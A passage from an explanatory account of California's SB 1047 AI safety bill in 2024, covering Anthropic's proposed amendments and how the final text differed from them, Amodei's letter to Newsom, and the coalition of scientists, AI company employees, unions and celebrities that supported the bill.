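Under the July text, the state could sue a developer whose safety and security protocol fell short of "reasonable assurance". Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew enough to set or judge such a standard. The company's leaders, including chief executive Dario Amodei, had spent months drafting its Responsible Scaling Policy, and the first product launch still exposed many ambiguities in it. Anthropic also argued that a state office that had never built a frontier model might choose the wrong tests, and companies would then have to spend their effort on them.

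Anthropic proposed a system of deterrence. Every developer of a covered model would publish an SSP, but the state would not decide what went into it. Before a catastrophe, the state would mainly make sure that developers published their SSPs and did not misrepresent how far they followed them. After a catastrophe, a developer would share liability if its SSP had fallen short of best practice and the shortfall had materially contributed to the harm, even if somebody else had misused the model.

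That last rule goes further than courts usually do with manufacturers. Dempsey wrote that courts rightly don't hold a laptop's maker responsible when a terrorist uses the laptop to plan an attack, because the maker can't realistically prevent it, but an AI developer can train its model to refuse. Anthropic concluded that developers had a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable steps to prevent it, and it saw the bill mostly as a way to write this duty into existing negligence law.

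The proposal had advantages. Developers know more about their models than the state does, and a company that expects to pay for a disaster can change its precautions as it learns, without waiting for new regulations. Dempsey also expected it to appeal to people who doubted the danger, since they could skip precautions against risks they did not believe in and would bear the consequences if they were wrong.

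But deterrence is also weakest here. A company that sincerely believes a catastrophe is impossible will not fear being liable for one, even though the public shares the risk. A company also cannot lose more than it owns. If a firm worth $20 billion could cause $100 billion of damage, the threat of a lawsuit would make it consider at most a fifth of the harm. Amodei partly acknowledged this problem in August, when he listed insurance regulation and private regulators among the ways to strengthen companies' incentives.

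Anthropic's detailed list of proposed amendments would have kept some enforcement before harm occurred. The state could have acted against a company that failed to write, publish or follow an SSP, that made materially false statements about it, or whose conduct posed an imminent, catastrophic risk to public safety. The legislature ultimately made larger concessions to developers on fines than Anthropic had requested.

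### What changed in August

The committee approved the amended bill on 15 August by 11 votes to 3, according to FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The new wording appeared on 19 August, and the Assembly amended the bill again on 22 August. The table compares the 3 July text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), with Anthropic's requests and the text the legislature passed.

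| Provision | Text of 3 July | Anthropic's request | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines before harm | For any violation, up to 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | Only for lacking, not publishing or not following an SSP, for false statements about it, or for imminent catastrophic risk | For developers, same amounts, but only if the violation causes harm or theft or poses an imminent threat |
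| Frontier Model Division | Issues guidance, adjusts thresholds, advises the attorney general | Abolish it; let the Government Operations Agency raise the threshold | Abolished; the agency takes over thresholds, guidance and rules for auditors |
| Uniform pricing | Required | Remove | Removed |
| Customer checks by cloud providers | Required | Remove | Kept, with smaller fines |
| Perjury | Applies to false certificates of compliance | Remove | Removed |
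| Deletion of models | A court may order it after harm or under imminent threat | Replace with secure storage of a few copies | No longer mentioned |
| Fine-tuning threshold | 3 × 10^25 operations | $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever is greater | 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower scope | Violations, and unreasonable risk from any model; contractors need their own complaints channel | False statements about an SSP or failure to follow it; no duties for contractors | Same scope; contractors' staff can use the developer's channel |
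| Audits | Yearly from 2028 | None | Yearly from 2026, with binding rules for auditors |
| Injunctions (court orders) | Only after harm or under imminent threat | No separate request | No such limit in the text |

The letter also contained several smaller requests. Anthropic wanted courts to consider the quality of a company's SSP when deciding whether the company had taken reasonable care, and the final text included this. It also wanted developers to publish a redacted SSP instead of filing it with the Frontier Model Division. The legislature agreed but gave the attorney general the right to see the full version.

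The July text required developers to specify their tests before training began, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. Anthropic objected that training could take months and that testing methods would change in that time. The final text still required repeatable tests, but before release rather than before training. It also fixed a circularity Anthropic had identified, in which the July text could have stopped outsiders from testing a model until someone had tested it.

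Anthropic made less progress on the definition of critical harm. It wanted to exclude American military and intelligence operations and to drop the vague category of other harms of comparable gravity. The legislature kept the category, and instead of a military exclusion, the final text had a narrower exception for cases where the bill's rules strictly conflicted with a developer's federal contract.

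Anthropic's letter lists fifteen changes. By a rough count, the legislature made five in full and seven in part, and refused three. The three it refused would have dropped the customer checks, narrowed the grounds for whistleblowing and extended the deadline for reporting incidents. Anthropic may have had little influence on some of the other twelve. Startups had also objected to uniform pricing, and Calvin, explaining the amendments for the sponsors, said the Frontier Model Division was removed in response to people who feared too much bureaucracy.

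### Where the final text was stricter or more lenient than it looked

News reports presented the change to enforcement as the most important one. Under the amended bill, a company could be fined if its violation had caused any bodily injury or property damage, and the attorney general could still ask a court to order a company to comply before anyone had suffered harm. Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* therefore overstated the change when it reported that the attorney general could no longer sue a company for negligent safety practices before a catastrophe.

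The August amendments removed a limit on court orders from the bill. The July version would have let a court order a company to modify, shut down or delete a model only if the model had caused harm or posed an imminent threat. The final text listed "injunctive or declaratory relief" among the remedies without that condition. Calvin presented this as a simplification, since the courts' own test of irreparable injury still applied. The two limits might have had much the same effect in practice.

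The restriction on fines also did not apply to cloud companies that neglected their customer checks. They could be fined even if nobody was harmed. The maximum fine for a first violation was $50,000, whereas the July text had allowed 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. For a model just over the $100 million threshold, the earlier maximum was about $10 million, or 200 times as much. Later violations could cost $100,000 each, with a limit of $10 million on related ones.

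The final text set the fine-tuning threshold at $10 million, as Anthropic had suggested, but left out Anthropic's formula, which would have used 10 percent of the original model's cost if that was higher. It was always higher for models covered because of their original training, since these had by definition cost more than $100 million. For a $1 billion model, Anthropic's threshold would have been $100 million, so fewer companies that fine-tuned the largest models would have taken on a developer's duties.

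The Government Operations Agency also got more power than Anthropic had proposed. Anthropic wanted the agency to be able to raise the threshold for covered models so that the bill would apply to fewer of them over time. The final text let the agency raise or lower the number of operations that set the threshold. The Board of Frontier Models grew from five members to nine and gained seats for experts in weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety.

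### A poor safety plan that has harmed nobody

Suppose a company spends $150 million on computing power to train a model and publishes an SSP with weak tests. The model goes into use in 2026 and causes no harm.

Under the July text, the weak plan is itself a violation because it does not provide reasonable assurance against critical harm. The attorney general can seek a fine of up to $15 million, and up to $45 million for a later violation. The company must send its plan to the Frontier Model Division, which can advise the attorney general to act. But no court can order the company to change or shut down the model, because it has not caused harm or posed an imminent threat.

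Under the final text, a company's plan that falls short of reasonable care is still a violation, but the attorney general can't fine the company for it. The attorney general can ask a judge to order improvements, but would have to persuade the judge that the poor plan threatened irreparable injury. The company faces more public pressure than before, because anyone can read the redacted plan and an outside auditor has to record the company's failures in a report that the company must publish, also with redactions.

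If a criminal later uses the model to do $2 million of damage, and the weak tests are to blame, the developer can be fined $15 million. The attorney general can also seek damages.

If a company published no plan at all, Anthropic's proposal would have let the state act immediately. The final text let the state request a court order but not a fine. The sponsors thus gave up a penalty for the most basic breach of the bill, even though Anthropic had been willing to keep it.

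### A firm that spends $4 million on fine-tuning

Under the July text, a smaller firm that downloaded another company's covered model and spent $4 million on computing power to fine-tune it would have no duties as a developer. The original developer would remain responsible for the modified copy. The test was based only on the number of operations used, with a threshold of 3 × 10^25. At the prices the sponsors assumed, $1 million would buy about 10^24 operations, so the firm would use about 4 × 10^24, well below the threshold.

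This exemption would not have lasted if computing power kept getting cheaper. Once the price fell to two-fifteenths of its 2024 level, the same $4 million would have bought 3 × 10^25 operations, and the firm would have become a developer with the full set of duties. If the price halved every two years, this would have happened in about 2030. The Frontier Model Division could have raised the threshold before then, but it was not required to protect small firms in particular.

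Under the August amendments, the firm would become a developer only if it spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning, and no agency could change that figure. Calvin added that earlier work by others did not count towards the total, so if somebody else had already spent $8 million fine-tuning the model, the firm would not become a developer by adding its $4 million. He expected the courts to deal with companies that deliberately split one large job to avoid the threshold.

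The original developer's position became less clear. Because of the apparent drafting mistake in the definition of a derivative, a copy fine-tuned for $4 million did not count as one. Read literally, the final text left nobody with a developer's duties for that copy. The original developer still had to consider, in its tests, what others might do to the model after release, including fine-tuning. A court would also have had to ask whether the original model had materially helped to cause the harm. Calvin explained that the original developer would not be liable if a criminal could have built an equally dangerous model from scratch just as easily.

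### Anthropic's second letter

On 21 August, Amodei wrote to Governor Newsom that the amended bill was "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill" and that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he added that the company was not certain of this (Anthropic, 2024).

The benefits Amodei listed were close to the core safety proposals in the July letter. He said that some companies still had no safety plan, that others were vague about theirs, and that nothing stopped a company from misleading the public about its tests. The bill would make every large developer adopt a plan and be honest about it. It would also tie a developer's liability to the plan's quality, giving companies a reason to invest in the science of reducing risk. Amodei thought serious misuse might become possible within one to three years. He would have preferred federal rules but doubted that Congress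 would act in time.

Amodei's first remaining concern was the audits, which Anthropic had not mentioned in July. The agency's guidance to developers was not binding, but its rules for auditors were, and every developer had to hire an auditor. The auditor would judge whether the developer had taken "reasonable care", a phrase open to wide interpretation. Amodei worried that the state could use the audits to bring back the detailed control that the amendments had removed. He did not expect this, but he thought the wording was ambiguous enough to allow it. The schedule was also a problem, because audits were to start in 2026 but the agency had until January 2027 to issue its rules.

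He also objected that the attorney general could enforce the whole bill through court orders before any harm had occurred. He still had concerns about the customer checks, the 72-hour deadline and the broad whistleblower protections. He considered these burdens "likely to be manageable" if the state used its powers with restraint.

The August letter was favourable, and many people read it as support, but Anthropic did not endorse the bill. The July letter's subject line included the words "support if amended", while the August letter's gave only the bill's number and its author's name. Amodei set out the pros and cons to help Newsom decide and did not ask him to sign. The July promise did not apply, because it depended on the legislature making every change. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, said publicly that the letter was a view of costs and benefits, not an endorsement. Anthropic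 formally endorsed Wiener's next AI safety bill, SB 53, in September 2025, KQED reported.

The distinction probably mattered to Newsom. An endorsement would have let him say that a company the bill would regulate had asked him to sign it. Amodei's letter gave him only evidence that a leading developer could accept the bill. It undercut the claim that the rules were impossible to follow, but it also listed flaws that a hesitant governor could quote.

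### Whether the amendments made the bill workable or gutted it

In a statement quoted by Silicon Republic, Wiener called the proposals he had accepted "very reasonable" and said he had addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and many others in the industry. Amodei wrote that companies like his could probably comply with the amended bill, and that the changes had greatly reduced his earlier fears about the bill's effect on innovation.

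Critics on the other side thought the bill had lost too much. The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog described the changes as a loosening of legal liability, though it said the framework was intact. The amendments did weaken the bill, because the state could no longer fine a company for poor precautions before a disaster, and a fine that depends on harm comes too late for the victims. The attorney general could still seek a court order, but with a higher burden of proof and without the threat of a $15 million penalty.

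The amended bill still required developers to write a plan, test their models and hold back any that posed an unreasonable risk, so "gutted" is too strong a word. The July version required developers to send their plans to a state office but not to publish anything. The final text let the public read both the plans and the auditors' reports, and it started the audits two years earlier. The bill came to rely less on a regulator and more on publicity and the courts. Whether this would have worked depends on how many outsiders would have read the plans and how much the companies would have redacted.

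Russell Wald, deputy director of Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, told the Los Angeles Times that the amendments looked like an attempt "to appease a couple of leading AI companies" and did little for universities and open-source developers. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the outcome. A law built around safety plans like its own would cost it less than it would cost a competitor that had none, and courts would compare every company's plan with those of its rivals. That interest does not make Anthropic's arguments wrong, and the company also asked for changes, such as removing the pricing rule, that would have helped its rivals as much as itself.

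His criticism is less fair to the open-source amendments. The $10 million threshold protected people who modify open-weight models, and the final text placed CalCompute within the University of California where possible. But his criticism is fair regarding the original developers of open-weight models, because the amendments reduced their responsibility for other people's changes but did not remove it.

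### Anthropic, its staff and Amazon

A documentary maker who spent months on the story of the bill had another explanation for Anthropic's position. According to the filmmaker, the company took a middle position to please both its safety-minded employees, who wanted it to support the bill, and Amazon, a major investor, which disliked the customer checks.

Anthropic's letters fit parts of this account. Amazon runs one of the world's largest cloud businesses, so the customer checks would have applied to it directly. Anthropic asked for the checks to be removed in July and complained in August that they were still in the bill. It said they duplicated federal requirements and had nothing to do with the safety of AI developers, an argument a cloud company could also have made.

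But the explanation rests on the account of one person, who named no employee or Amazon executive and cited no document. Anthropic's actions also make sense without it. The company had published its terms in July, the legislature met about half of them, and Anthropic then described the result as halfway and mildly favourable. The customer checks were one item in a long list in July, and in August Amodei put them among "miscellaneous other issues", after the audits and the court orders. If Amazon did influence the letters, it most likely affected that one request. Pressure from employees is also plausible, and it might help explain why Anthropic stated a favourable view at all when most large AI companies opposed the bill.

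### Whether other opponents changed their minds

The sponsors were also considering the concerns of open-source developers, academics, startups and cloud providers, which Calvin mentions in his explanation of the amendments. Wiener also needed votes, and Christian Grose, a political scientist at the University of Southern California, told the Los Angeles Times that some of the changes might make the bill more likely to pass. The newspaper's *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024) also quoted Wicks as saying after the hearing that legislators were looking for guardrails that would not stifle innovation.

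None of the main opponents dropped their opposition. On the day of the committee vote, eight members of Congress from California wrote to Newsom, urging him to veto the bill if it reached him. The same day, Pluribus News' *AI ‘doomsday’ bill survives crucial Calif. test* described the amendments as an attempt to calm industry critics. Meta declined to discuss them. A week earlier its state policy manager, Kevin McKinley, had called the bill "a really hard bill to red line and fix", which suggests that no list of amendments would have satisfied the company. Wald said he was still opposed.

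On 23 August, when the new text was available, the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies urged members of the Assembly to vote no. They wrote in their *Floor Alert* (California Chamber of Commerce, 2024) that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could repair the bill, and that they wanted a national approach instead. No amendment could have met that demand, because any version of SB 1047 would have been a state law. Ghaffary (2024) reported for Bloomberg that OpenAI also remained opposed when the Assembly voted on 28 August.

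At least one technology founder who had opposed the bill changed his mind, but only because he thought the amended version would do almost nothing. Anthropic was the only large AI developer that visibly changed its position because of the amendments.

Dempsey predicted that a narrower bill would win over a wider range of people, but it did not, at least in the two weeks before the final votes. Amodei wrote that the bill had attracted so much opposition partly because its supporters had underestimated the harm done by burdensome or illogical rules "until very late in the process". By mid-August many opponents had already committed themselves publicly, and some objected to any state law on frontier AI, an objection Wiener could not resolve by amending the bill.

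## How supporters recruited scientists, AI company employees, unions and Hollywood

In July 2024 the public dispute over SB 1047 was still mostly among people in the AI business. Wiener compared it to the fight between the Jets and the Sharks, the street gangs in *West Side Story*. Fortune (2024) described the two sides as AI safety experts and some of the best-known venture capitalists in technology. By the end of September the bill's supporters also included film stars, large unions and the country's biggest feminist organisation. *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, a pro-bill commentary in the newsletter Transformer, called them an "unlikely coalition".

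Most of the prominent names came forward within seven weeks:

| Date in 2024 | Supporters | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Lawrence Lessig | Wrote to Newsom and the leaders of both houses |
| 22 August | Two former OpenAI employees | Wrote in support of the bill |
| 26 August | Elon Musk | Posted on X, his social network |
| Early September | A larger group of academics | Declared their support |
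| 9 September | At least 113 current and former employees of AI companies | Published an open letter |
| By 11 September | The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and two women's groups | Wrote to Newsom |
| 24 September | More than 125 actors, directors and other artists | Published an open letter to Newsom |

Supporters could try to influence legislators until the final vote on 29 August. After that, they had to persuade only Newsom. In mid-September he said his decision might depend on who had spoken to him last and how persuasive they had been, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom to sign AI* (2024).

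### Scientists and legal scholars

The sponsors found scientists easily, because Hinton, Bengio and Russell had all signed CAIS's 2023 statement on extinction. Hinton and Bengio had won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and Russell directed a centre for AI safety research at the University of California, Berkeley. Lessig, a law professor at Harvard, had founded Creative Commons, which writes free licences for sharing creative work. The sponsors published the professors' letter on the campaign's website.

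In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), the four professors warned that removing the bill's basic measures would be a "historic mistake". They wrote eight days before the Assembly Appropriations Committee passed the August amendments, after Anthropic had asked for large cuts to the bill.

They called the bill the bare minimum. It required no licence, let companies assess their own risks, and did not impose strict liability, which would have made developers pay for a catastrophe however careful they had been. They admitted that nobody knew exactly what the dangers were or when they would arrive, but thought them likely enough to justify testing and believed some could appear within years.

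Some investors had dismissed the dangers as science fiction. The professors replied that if the investors were right, companies should not mind being accountable for preventing those dangers, and if they were wrong, the state would be irresponsible not to prepare. The first half of this reply would be stronger for a law that relied only on liability. A company whose models can't cause a catastrophe will never pay damages for one, but SB 1047 would still have required it to write a safety plan and run tests.

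The professors had a stronger answer to the claim that startups would leave California. The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and it applied to every developer that did business in the state, so a company could not have avoided it by moving its head office. Large developers had also voluntarily promised many of the same measures. The professors did not trust such promises when companies had so much to gain by breaking them, and they cited Boeing as an example of what happens when regulators let an industry supervise itself.

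Bengio followed the letter with an opinion article in Fortune. Hinton gave Senator Scott Wiener's office a statement asking for legislation "with real teeth" and calling California a natural place to start. The office reprinted the statement after the veto. In early September another group of academics, again including Lessig, conceded that the bill did not address every risk but called it a solid step forward.

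Wiener cited these supporters when prominent politicians attacked the bill. After former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi called it ill informed, he answered that some of the world's leading pioneers of machine learning supported it. This was a good answer to the charge of ignorance, but it didn't settle the scientific question, because other well-known researchers, including Meta's Yann LeCun, opposed the bill.

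### Employees of the AI companies

The employees' letter of 9 September was harder for the companies to dismiss because its signatories worked, or had worked, at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, among others. They wrote that the most powerful models might soon make it easier to obtain biological weapons and to attack critical infrastructure. According to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill*, they also wrote that companies could feasibly test for such abilities and add reasonable safeguards.

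People who built or tested the models helped supporters more by addressing feasibility than by warning of danger. Professors could also say that AI was dangerous, but they were less well placed to answer opponents' argument that developers could not do what the bill required.

Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* counted 113 signatories and repeated the San Francisco Standard's finding that 37 of them were current employees of companies that opposed the bill. Nineteen of the 37 worked at Google DeepMind. Axios put the total at about 120, and the sponsors later claimed more than 120, probably because people kept signing.

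Several signatories were senior. Chris Olah co-founded Anthropic, Jan Leike had co-led OpenAI's team for controlling AI systems more capable than people, and Rob Keele was head of legal at Musk's company xAI. Hinton, formerly of Google, also signed this letter, so the sponsors' lists of scientists and employees overlap.

The 37 signatories were a tiny, self-selected fraction of the staff at the companies that opposed the bill, so the letter can't show what most employees thought. It did show that staff did not unanimously support the official position. Current employees, unlike former ones, took a risk by publicly contradicting their employer.

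AI company employees had their own reason to care about the bill, because it included whistleblower protections. Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, who had left OpenAI and criticised it publicly, wrote in support of the bill in August and also signed the September letter. In The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024), one advocate of the protections said they should extend beyond known risks, since AI might cause harms that nobody could yet predict. Meta, Microsoft and Google had said little about the protections in their long letters to legislators. Objecting to them would have been awkward, because it would have invited questions about what the companies' employees might reveal.

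Some of the signatories also worked with the campaign. After the veto, the sponsors offered journalists interviews with three former OpenAI employees, Saunders, Cullen O'Keefe and Jeffrey Wu. Requests for them, and for Bengio, Russell, Lessig and several actors, all went to a CAIS address. So by the end of September CAIS was coordinating press work for most of the coalition, though this doesn't prove that it had recruited everyone or organised the employees' letter.

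### Elon Musk and the startups

Musk announced his support on 26 August, two days before the Assembly's vote. He wrote that the decision was "a tough call" and would upset some people, but that California "should probably pass" the bill. His reason, quoted in The Hill's *Elon Musk comes out in support of California AI legislation*, was that for more than 20 years he had wanted AI regulated like any other product that might endanger the public.

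Musk's link to the sponsors was Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser. Semafor's *AI safety bill driven by fears Trump would reverse efforts to rein* (2024) had pointed out the connection in June. The blogger at Astral Codex Ten guessed that Hendrycks deserved much of the credit for Musk's decision to support the bill. Given Hendrycks's job, the two men very plausibly discussed it, but Musk had also been warning about AI for years and may have needed little persuading.

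Critics could ask whether Hendrycks had a financial interest in Musk's company, xAI, but he said he had turned down about $20 million of its equity. Astral Codex Ten first said that he had given this equity away. The blogger later explained in a footnote that the stake Hendrycks gave up was in Gray Swan and was worth far less.

Musk appealed to people the other supporters could not reach. Opponents portrayed the bill as an attempt by overprotective Democrats to hold back progress, a charge that was hard to make against a man who built rockets and complained about regulators. His company xAI was also training large models and might soon have had to comply with the bill. But Musk had endorsed Donald Trump for president in July, which made him a poor advocate with a Democratic governor. He also said only that California should "probably" pass the bill, while the professors supported it strongly.

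The sponsors also named Imbue, Magic and Notion, startups that develop or use AI, as supporters. The names were useful because many opponents claimed to speak for startups, but three companies are weak evidence of what startups in general thought.

### Unions, women's groups and young people

The Service Employees International Union (SEIU), with nearly two million members, supported SB 1047 before the actors did. By the time of the veto, the sponsors also listed the food and commercial workers' union, the Iron Workers and the California Federation of Labor Unions as supporters. Economic Security California Action may well have been the sponsor that approached the unions, since its economic focus gave it more in common with them than the other two sponsors had.

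SAG-AFTRA, which represents about 160,000 film, television and radio performers, appealed to its members on X on 10 September to support the bill. The next day, The Verge's *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety* (2024) published the union's letter to Newsom. The union called the bill "a measured first step" and described the tests it would require for disasters such as attacks on infrastructure and the development of biological weapons. It also described how companies had copied its members' likenesses and strangers had put their faces into pornography without their consent.

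The union was experienced in this kind of lobbying and was following 18 other state and federal AI bills, mostly about copyright, deepfakes and digital replicas, which are computer-generated copies of a performer's voice or body. SB 1047 dealt with none of these subjects and was the first AI bill outside the entertainment industry that the union had supported.

The National Organization for Women (NOW), which has about 500,000 members, made a similar case. Its president, Christian Nunes, wrote that the dangers AI experts described would disproportionately harm vulnerable groups, including women. In an interview, she called the bill part of a broader effort to hold large technology companies accountable. NOW had earlier supported bans on deepfake pornography. Fund Her, a political committee that helps progressive women win office in California, was more concerned with the distant future. It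 warned of a race to build the first AI that thinks independently and wrote that once such an AI existed, it would be too late to impose safeguards.

Both women's groups compared AI with social media. Valerie McGinty, Fund Her's founder, said that social media had done children great harm that was hard to reverse. An online petition addressed to Newsom, *Governor Newsom*, made the same comparison. Encode used it again a year later in its *SB 53 Coalition Letter* (2025), which gathered youth and child-safety groups behind Wiener's next bill.

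The comparison with social media was effective for recruiting because a parents' group could accept it without forming a view on biological weapons. The group only had to believe that governments had waited too long to regulate social media. The comparison was a weaker argument for SB 1047 in particular, because social media harmed millions of users gradually, and a law that dealt only with catastrophes would not have prevented any of that harm.

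Encode recruited young people through its own network. By the end, it counted more than 100 youth leaders among the bill's supporters. Encode's Sunny Gandhi argued that young people would live longest with the consequences if companies moved too fast. He also called AI an exciting technology and said the state did not have to choose between safety and innovation.

In September these groups adapted their arguments to Newsom. Scientists and AI employees had already told him why the bill was needed, and unions and women's groups could add that signing it would please their supporters. Nunes reminded him that women had voted for him repeatedly, partly because he had stood up to lobbyists on abortion and equal pay, and wrote that California's AI safety standards "will change the world". Hendrycks told The Verge that signing could be Newsom's "Pat Brown moment", after the governor who signed a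 pioneering law on car exhaust in 1966. Other states had often copied California's rules, so Newsom could expect credit well outside California.

### How the Hollywood letter came about

Encode worked to recruit SAG-AFTRA's famous members individually, because the union's endorsement did not guarantee that they would do anything. Dean Ball, the policy researcher who had debated Calvin in May, later wrote that Encode brought in more than a hundred members of the union.

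At least 11 SAG-AFTRA members had posted on social media in support of the bill before the open letter appeared, including Mark Ruffalo, Joseph Gordon-Levitt, Alyssa Milano, Piper Perabo and Sean Astin.

Meanwhile, on 17 September, Newsom visited SAG-AFTRA's headquarters in Los Angeles and signed two bills on digital replicas that more directly addressed what the union wanted. According to SAG-AFTRA, AB 2602 required a performer's informed consent before anyone used a replica, and AB 1836 protected the voices and likenesses of dead performers.

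Newsom could now veto SB 1047 and still say that he had protected actors from AI. *Hollywood is coming out in force for California's AI safety bill* (Lovely, 2024) cites a person in contact with the celebrities, who said that some of them felt the governor had "played them" and wanted the public to think he had signed every AI bill they cared about. The same person said that others still trusted him.

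The artists published their letter on 24 September, six days before Newsom's deadline to sign or veto the bill. More than 125 people had signed it, including the directors J.J. Abrams, Ava DuVernay, Judd Apatow and Adam McKay, the producer Shonda Rhimes, and the actors Jane Fonda, Mark Hamill, Pedro Pascal and Mahershala Ali. SAG-AFTRA's president, Fran Drescher, its chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, its secretary-treasurer, Joely Fisher, and 12 members of its national board also signed.

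Lovely's anonymous contact said one of the signatories wrote the letter, but did not say which one. Lovely took this as a sign of real enthusiasm. It is some evidence that the campaign did not write the letter for the celebrities, but the only source is one person close to the effort. Lovely was also sympathetic to the bill and, as Astral Codex Ten mentions, belonged to the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about catastrophic risks from AI.

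The artists thanked Newsom for the two replica bills but distinguished SB 1047 from them, writing that it was "about protecting everyone". After the signing ceremony, Newsom could argue that he had already done actors two favours, so the artists presented SB 1047 as a bill for the whole public rather than a third favour to them.

The Hollywood supporters relied on the authority of people who knew more about catastrophic risks than actors did. They said that grave threats from AI were no longer science fiction and cited the AI company employees' letter from two weeks earlier, which warned of biological weapons and cyberattacks. In a passage that Deadline reproduced, they said SB 1047 would put in place the safeguards that these insiders were asking for. NOW and Fund Her had also relied on the experts' warnings. The coalition was broad, but its case that a catastrophe was possible came from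 a much smaller group of researchers and AI employees.

The artists ended the letter with an openly political appeal to Newsom. "We are your supporters. We voted for you," they wrote, adding that they wanted to keep believing he would stand up for everyone and not only for "a few Silicon Valley giants". Many had backed him or worked with him before. Abrams had given $32,400 to his 2022 campaign, Fonda had fought oil drilling alongside him, and Ruffalo, Hamill, Milano and Rhimes were among those who had supported him in the 2021 recall election.

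Some signatories also campaigned individually. Astin sent Newsom a long personal letter that day, arguing that the state still needed SB 1047 because no other bill dealt with the largest models and the computing clusters behind them. Jason George, a *Grey's Anatomy* actor who had helped negotiate the end of the 2023 actors' strike, compared Hinton to the physicist in the film *Oppenheimer*. Hamill posted that it was time for California to set the standard, the Daily Dot reported.

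The celebrities who backed the bill drew attention to it, and they also had a relationship with the governor that the scientists and Encode lacked. Their support made a veto more uncomfortable for him, but it came too late to do much else because he had publicly expressed doubts about the bill the week before.

### Whether the allies shared the worry about catastrophe

Ball thought this success had a downside. In *What Comes After SB 1047?*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional the day after the veto, he wrote that the actors Encode had recruited knew little about catastrophic risk, and that some of them dismissed it but supported the bill anyway. He argued that they disliked technology in general and AI in particular, and would back anything that "hurts AI".

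Ball opposed the bill but was not hostile to the people behind it. He considered the AI safety movement mostly pro-science and wary of heavy state intervention, and he feared it would give up those views to keep its new allies.

He was right that some supporters rejected the more dramatic warnings. In a campaign video, the comedian Adam Conover called much of the talk about a robot uprising "fluff and BS and marketing", but he added that the billionaires who ran the industry were causing real risks and doing too little to prevent them. SB 1047 covered both rebellious AI and criminals using a model to attack a power grid, so someone who dismissed the first danger could still want companies to check for the second.

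SAG-AFTRA's letter is better evidence for Ball's view. It described the catastrophes the bill was meant to prevent, but the experience it cited was of deepfakes and stolen likenesses, which the bill would not have covered. Astral Codex Ten, which supported the bill, thought the letter made the union sound willing to support almost any bill against AI, however remote from its concerns. Nunes's remarks about holding technology companies accountable also support Ball's view. For NOW, and probably for the union, SB 1047 was one part of a larger struggle with the tech industry.

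The Hollywood letter does not fit Ball's description nearly as well. It began by praising AI's "dazzling potential" and named the same dangers as the AI employees had. Fund Her also worried about an AI that people could no longer restrain, which is close to what the AI safety movement feared. George, the actor, said he was not afraid of AI and only wanted guardrails on it. Even in its own industry, the union has been more moderate than Ball suggested. The 2023 strike ended with a rule that studios must get performers' consent for digital replicas and pay for them, which regulates the technology without banning it.

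At least two of the celebrities already had a connection to AI safety. Gordon-Levitt was a long-time effective altruist, according to Astral Codex Ten, and his wife, Tasha McCauley, was one of the OpenAI directors who voted to fire chief executive Sam Altman in 2023. McKay had directed *Don't Look Up*, a film about people who ignore an approaching comet, which many AI safety advocates saw as a metaphor for their own situation. After the veto, Ruffalo and Gordon-Levitt again insisted that AI safety was a present concern and not science fiction in a TIME article, *Governor Newsom's Veto on the AI Bill Was a Mistake*.

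None of this shows what all 125 signatories believed. People write open letters to persuade, and someone who detested AI could easily have signed this one. Lovely's contact said that many of the celebrities had read the whole bill and formed opinions on particular sections, but this claim again comes from one anonymous ally. Ball offered no evidence about how many of the actors dismissed catastrophic risk. The signatories were most likely a mixture of a few committed people, some who accepted the experts' warnings without studying them, and others who mainly wanted someone to restrain the technology companies.

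SAG-AFTRA, NOW and the celebrities wrote to Newsom after the legislature had passed SB 1047, so they could not add rules on deepfakes or jobs in return for their support. This timing limits how much harm the mix of causes could have done to the bill, which was still aimed only at catastrophes when they endorsed it.

A future bill would differ from SB 1047 because allies who join early can ask for changes to it. Unions in particular had other priorities. At a later press conference in California, Liz Shuler, president of the American labour federation AFL-CIO, demanded that politicians protect working people and involve unions before making decisions on AI. An organisation with that agenda might lose interest in a bill that dealt only with biological weapons and cyberattacks, or want to turn it into a bill about employment.

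Ball's critics replied that a coalition does not need a common motive. Astral Codex Ten compared the situation to the Second World War, in which the Western democracies fought beside the Soviet Union without becoming communist. The blogger also doubted that a more moderate approach would win over opponents, since Wiener had already weakened the bill considerably and the large technology companies had ignored the concessions and kept predicting disaster. He said Ball should identify any group of opponents that would have accepted a slightly weaker version.

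The blogger also thought that the two sides had moved closer together. The socialist magazines *Jacobin* and *Current Affairs* had both published articles friendly to the bill, although the blogger admitted that the *Jacobin* article was weaker evidence than it looked because Lovely wrote it. Nathan Robinson, the editor of *Current Affairs*, wrote that he had thought most claims about AI were hype until he used it. Meanwhile, people worried about AI in the far future had begun to pay more attention to nearer dangers such as bioterrorism and inequality.

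The reply is convincing about SB 1047, because the allies asked for nothing and the bill would have had fewer supporters without them, but it is less convincing about the kind of law a permanent alliance might produce. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, strongly supported the bill but shared Ball's fear of rules for every use of AI. He expected such rules to burden ordinary businesses without preventing a catastrophe. After the veto, advocates had to decide, among other things, whether to seek a broader alliance anyway.

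### The sponsors' final count

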